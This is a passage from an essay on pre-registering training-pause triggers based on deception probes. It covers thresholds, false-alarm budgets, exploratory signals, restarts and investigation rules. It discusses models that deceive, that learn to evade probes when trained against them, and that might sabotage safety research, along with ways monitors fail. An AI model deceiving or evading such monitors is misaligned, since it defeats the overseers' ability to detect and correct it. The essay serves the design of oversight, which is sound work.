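A registration is a dated record of these choices, made before anyone sees the data. It has to be detailed because the choices vary, and a commitment that mentions only "our deception probe" could refer to any of several designs. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, compares two probe systems built to catch misuse. Anthropic's uses all the model's layers and both questions and answers, while Google DeepMind's uses a single middle layer and only the questions. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compares ordinary probes with "prompted probing", which uses extra computation when the model runs.

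Here is what a registration might contain for the invented trigger.

| Item | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | The exact weights of three deception probes, the layer each one reads and the rule for scoring a transcript | Swapping in a probe that gives a more convenient answer |
| Prompts | 2,000 per checkpoint, drawn at random from a stored pool after the checkpoint is saved | Choosing prompts for their scores |
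| Calibration set | 20,000 transcripts believed to be honest, with stories and discussions of deception in the same proportions as in the pool | Setting the threshold on unusually tame text |
| Threshold | The 99th percentile of the calibration scores for a flag, and 54 flags for an alarm | Moving the line after seeing the count |
| Schedule | 40 checkpoints at equal intervals | Extra looks, or skipped ones |
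| Family and error budget | 3 signals × 40 checkpoints = 120 tests, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false pause | Correcting for too few tests or too many |
| Confirmation | The same signal on 2,000 fresh transcripts from the same checkpoint, with 54 flags needed again | Pausing because of one unlucky batch |
| Decision | An outside auditor runs both tests, and two alarms mean a pause | Giving the benefit of the doubt to an expensive run |
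| Amendments | Published with a date and a reason, and valid only for checkpoints not yet tested | Rewriting the rule to fit the result |

The threshold of 54 is set to test whether the false-alarm rate is above 2 percent rather than 1, which allows for some drift in an honest model's rate. At exactly 2 percent, the average count is 40 and the chance of 54 or more is 1.9 percent. The chance of reaching 54 on two separate sets of transcripts is 0.036 percent, so the chance of this happening at least once in 120 tests is at most 4.3 percent.

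If a deceptive transcript has a 95 percent chance of a flag, as in the earlier example, one probe would work as follows.

| Share of transcripts in which the model deceives | Chance of a pause at that checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 0.01% |
| 2% | About 50% |
| 3% | About 99% |

A single test with the same limit on false pauses would need 64 flags, and would catch a model that deceives in 2 percent of transcripts only 21 percent of the time. The second batch of transcripts therefore more than doubles the chance of catching such a model. Even with the second batch, this trigger would almost certainly miss a model that deceives once in a thousand transcripts.

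The allowance for drift also has a limit. If an honest model's rate rose to 3 percent, each probe would trigger a false pause at nearly two checkpoints in three. The auditor should therefore run the probes at every checkpoint on some tasks where people can verify that the model was honest. A rate above 2 percent on those tasks would mean the probe no longer works. The registration has to name its replacement in advance, because otherwise someone could easily cancel an alarm by declaring the probe broken.

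### The exploratory tier

Three probes can't cover every form of misalignment, so the registration also needs a tier for everything else, including thousands of autoencoder features, new probes, investigators' hunches and future tools. Researchers could use these freely, with loose thresholds or none. A finding from this tier could open an investigation but couldn't pause training by itself.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then asking whether the model had caused it. Such conversations are roughly twice as likely to contain the kind of problem the company is looking for, so they are worth reading first, but the signal is far too weak to justify stopping a training run.

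Exploratory findings can also become confirmatory. The main signals use 4.3 of the 5 percentage points in the false-alarm budget, which leaves 0.7 for signals that investigators nominate during the run. If the registration allows 20 nominations, each can have a 0.035 percent chance of a false alarm. Investigators would freeze the nominated feature and its threshold and publish a dated entry before the auditor draws 2,000 fresh transcripts. An alarm would require 64 flags, regardless of how many features the investigators had searched.

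Fresh data can't rule out a harmless cause that persists, such as a shift towards fiction. The entry therefore has to list the harmless explanations the investigators can think of, and the calibration transcripts have to cover them.

### Signals nobody listed

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its capability tests in advance. It explained in its policy's changelog that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

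Both parts of this objection have support. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the tests before its release had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Internal signals can also be unexpected. When researchers compared a model's features before and after training that had made it broadly misaligned, the feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour represented a toxic persona. A list written beforehand might well have included "deception" and "power-seeking" but omitted a toxic persona.

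But a registration only sets when a developer must pause. The developer can still pause for any other reason, as OpenAI did in this case and as Anthropic's policy allows. Registration does harm if people treat a trigger that hasn't fired as proof of safety, or if managers dismiss every new worry because it isn't on the list.

Abandoning fixed tests means relying on more subjective assessments, which outsiders can dispute but can't easily check. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this subjectivity in its public list of policy changes, writing in February that ruling out one capability threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

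The same list shows why a fixed text is useful. Reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better. These departures were small, and the new tasks may have been an improvement, but anyone could recognise both as departures because the policy had named a deadline and a set of tasks. Anthropic concluded that it needed both better tracking and more flexible rules. That may be right for capability tests, but a trigger that fires automatically loses most of its value if people can change the rules after seeing the reading.

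A developer can keep its list of signals flexible by amending it, provided the amendments apply only to future data. Anthropic already publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and records the differences. In July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated AI research, explaining that the definition had "proven difficult to operationalize". A developer could publish changes to its list of signals in the same way, and run both the old and new versions for a few checkpoints so that everyone can see whether the change would have cancelled an alarm.

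### Training against the list

A developer that trains a model to lower its score on a deception probe may get a model that deceives in a way the probe can't detect. This can happen unintentionally. If engineers discard training recipes that raise the score, they are selecting for low scores, and some of the recipes they keep may score low only because the probe misses the deception. Published lists of signals also end up in the text that later models train on.

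Researchers disagree about how bad this is. In Redwood Research's essay on legible evidence, Ryan Greenblatt says one benefit of good detectors is that researchers can develop countermeasures by testing against them, or even by training against them if the detectors are robust enough. A reader replies that this would probably produce hidden misalignment, and asks whether any detector could be that robust. The reader's worry seems more important for a trigger, because a probe used in training can no longer serve as an independent check on that training. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's misuse probes address models that learn to evade them during reinforcement learning.

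A registration can reduce the problem but not solve it. It should forbid using the listed signals in training or in choosing between recipes. The developer can also keep the probes secret and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that contains them. Anyone who receives the file later can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody changed the probes, but nobody can work out the probes from the hash alone. This hides the probes from outsiders, and to some extent from future models, but not from the developer's own engineers. To test the model with a probe the engineers don't know, the auditor would need at least one that the developer has never seen, and enough access to the model to run it.

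Restarts need a rule as well. Suppose the trigger catches a certain kind of deceptive model 80 percent of the time. A developer that restarts after each pause with slightly different settings, without fixing the cause, would need five attempts on average to get a run with no alarm. Under the registration, these restarts should count as part of one run, and an alarm in any of them should stand until someone explains it.

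### New models and lost time

Registered probe weights may not stay useful for long, because probes can lose accuracy as a model is trained further and don't carry over to new models. For a later checkpoint or a new model, the registration can instead specify how to build the probe: the labelled texts, the relative depth of the layer, the training method, the random seed and the calibration set. A program can then build each new probe without anyone choosing between candidates. This procedure may produce a bad probe for some models, so the auditor also needs a minimum standard, such as catching a stated share of known lies, and a registered rule for what happens if a probe doesn't meet it.

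Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes in a personal capacity that he no longer sees interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar data from a new generation of models. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one imperfect safeguard, alongside behavioural tests and monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

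The registered trigger is compatible with that view. It limits how often an honest model causes a pause, provided the honest rate stays below 2 percent, and isn't meant to show with 99 percent confidence that the model is deceptive. Nanda's doubts matter more when the trigger doesn't fire. If probes are unreliable on new models, the detection rates in the table above are too optimistic, and a developer would be wrong to drop other safeguards because the trigger had not fired.

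To keep a deceptive model from training further during confirmation, the developer can hold the run for the few hours or days that the second test takes, and begin the long pause only if the model fails again. Even at the 2 percent rate, an honest model would set off only two or three such holds in the whole run. A hold of a day or two is a small burden compared with those OpenAI has accepted. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, and its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Holding the run works less well when a model is already acting on real systems, where the 30-minute rule makes more sense than a second batch of transcripts.

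### What the investigation has to find

The hypothetical trigger pauses training "until an investigation ends" but doesn't define what would end one. An investigation could end after an hour with a note that the flags looked harmless, or it could continue until the company lost patience.

If Greenblatt is right that internal evidence alone rarely persuades anyone, investigators should look for misbehaviour that many people can understand. An internal signal can show them where to search for an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. Activations might also support the view that a model sabotaged a piece of safety research deliberately, though Greenblatt would give such evidence only modest weight.

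He also warns that searching hard enough might make any model look misaligned. The registration should therefore fix the size of the search and name a trusted model for comparison.

A signal may pass both tests even though the search finds no bad behaviour. If training then resumed automatically, the trigger would only delay it, and the models that hide their behaviour best would benefit most. But requiring someone to explain the signal before training resumes might stop a harmless model for good, because researchers often can't explain a feature. Greenblatt compares a binding commitment to a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. The two sides of a bet have to agree beforehand on what happens if the result is unclear.

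One workable compromise is to set a deadline. Training resumes if investigators find a specific harmless cause and show that the signal disappears when they control for it. If they find misbehaviour, training stays paused. If they have found neither after, say, 30 days, people outside the company make the decision and publish their reasons. Anthropic's policy already requires some of the qualifications these people would need, since its external reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead and have no financial interest in the company. Those reviewers currently comment on Risk Reports but can't decide whether training continues.
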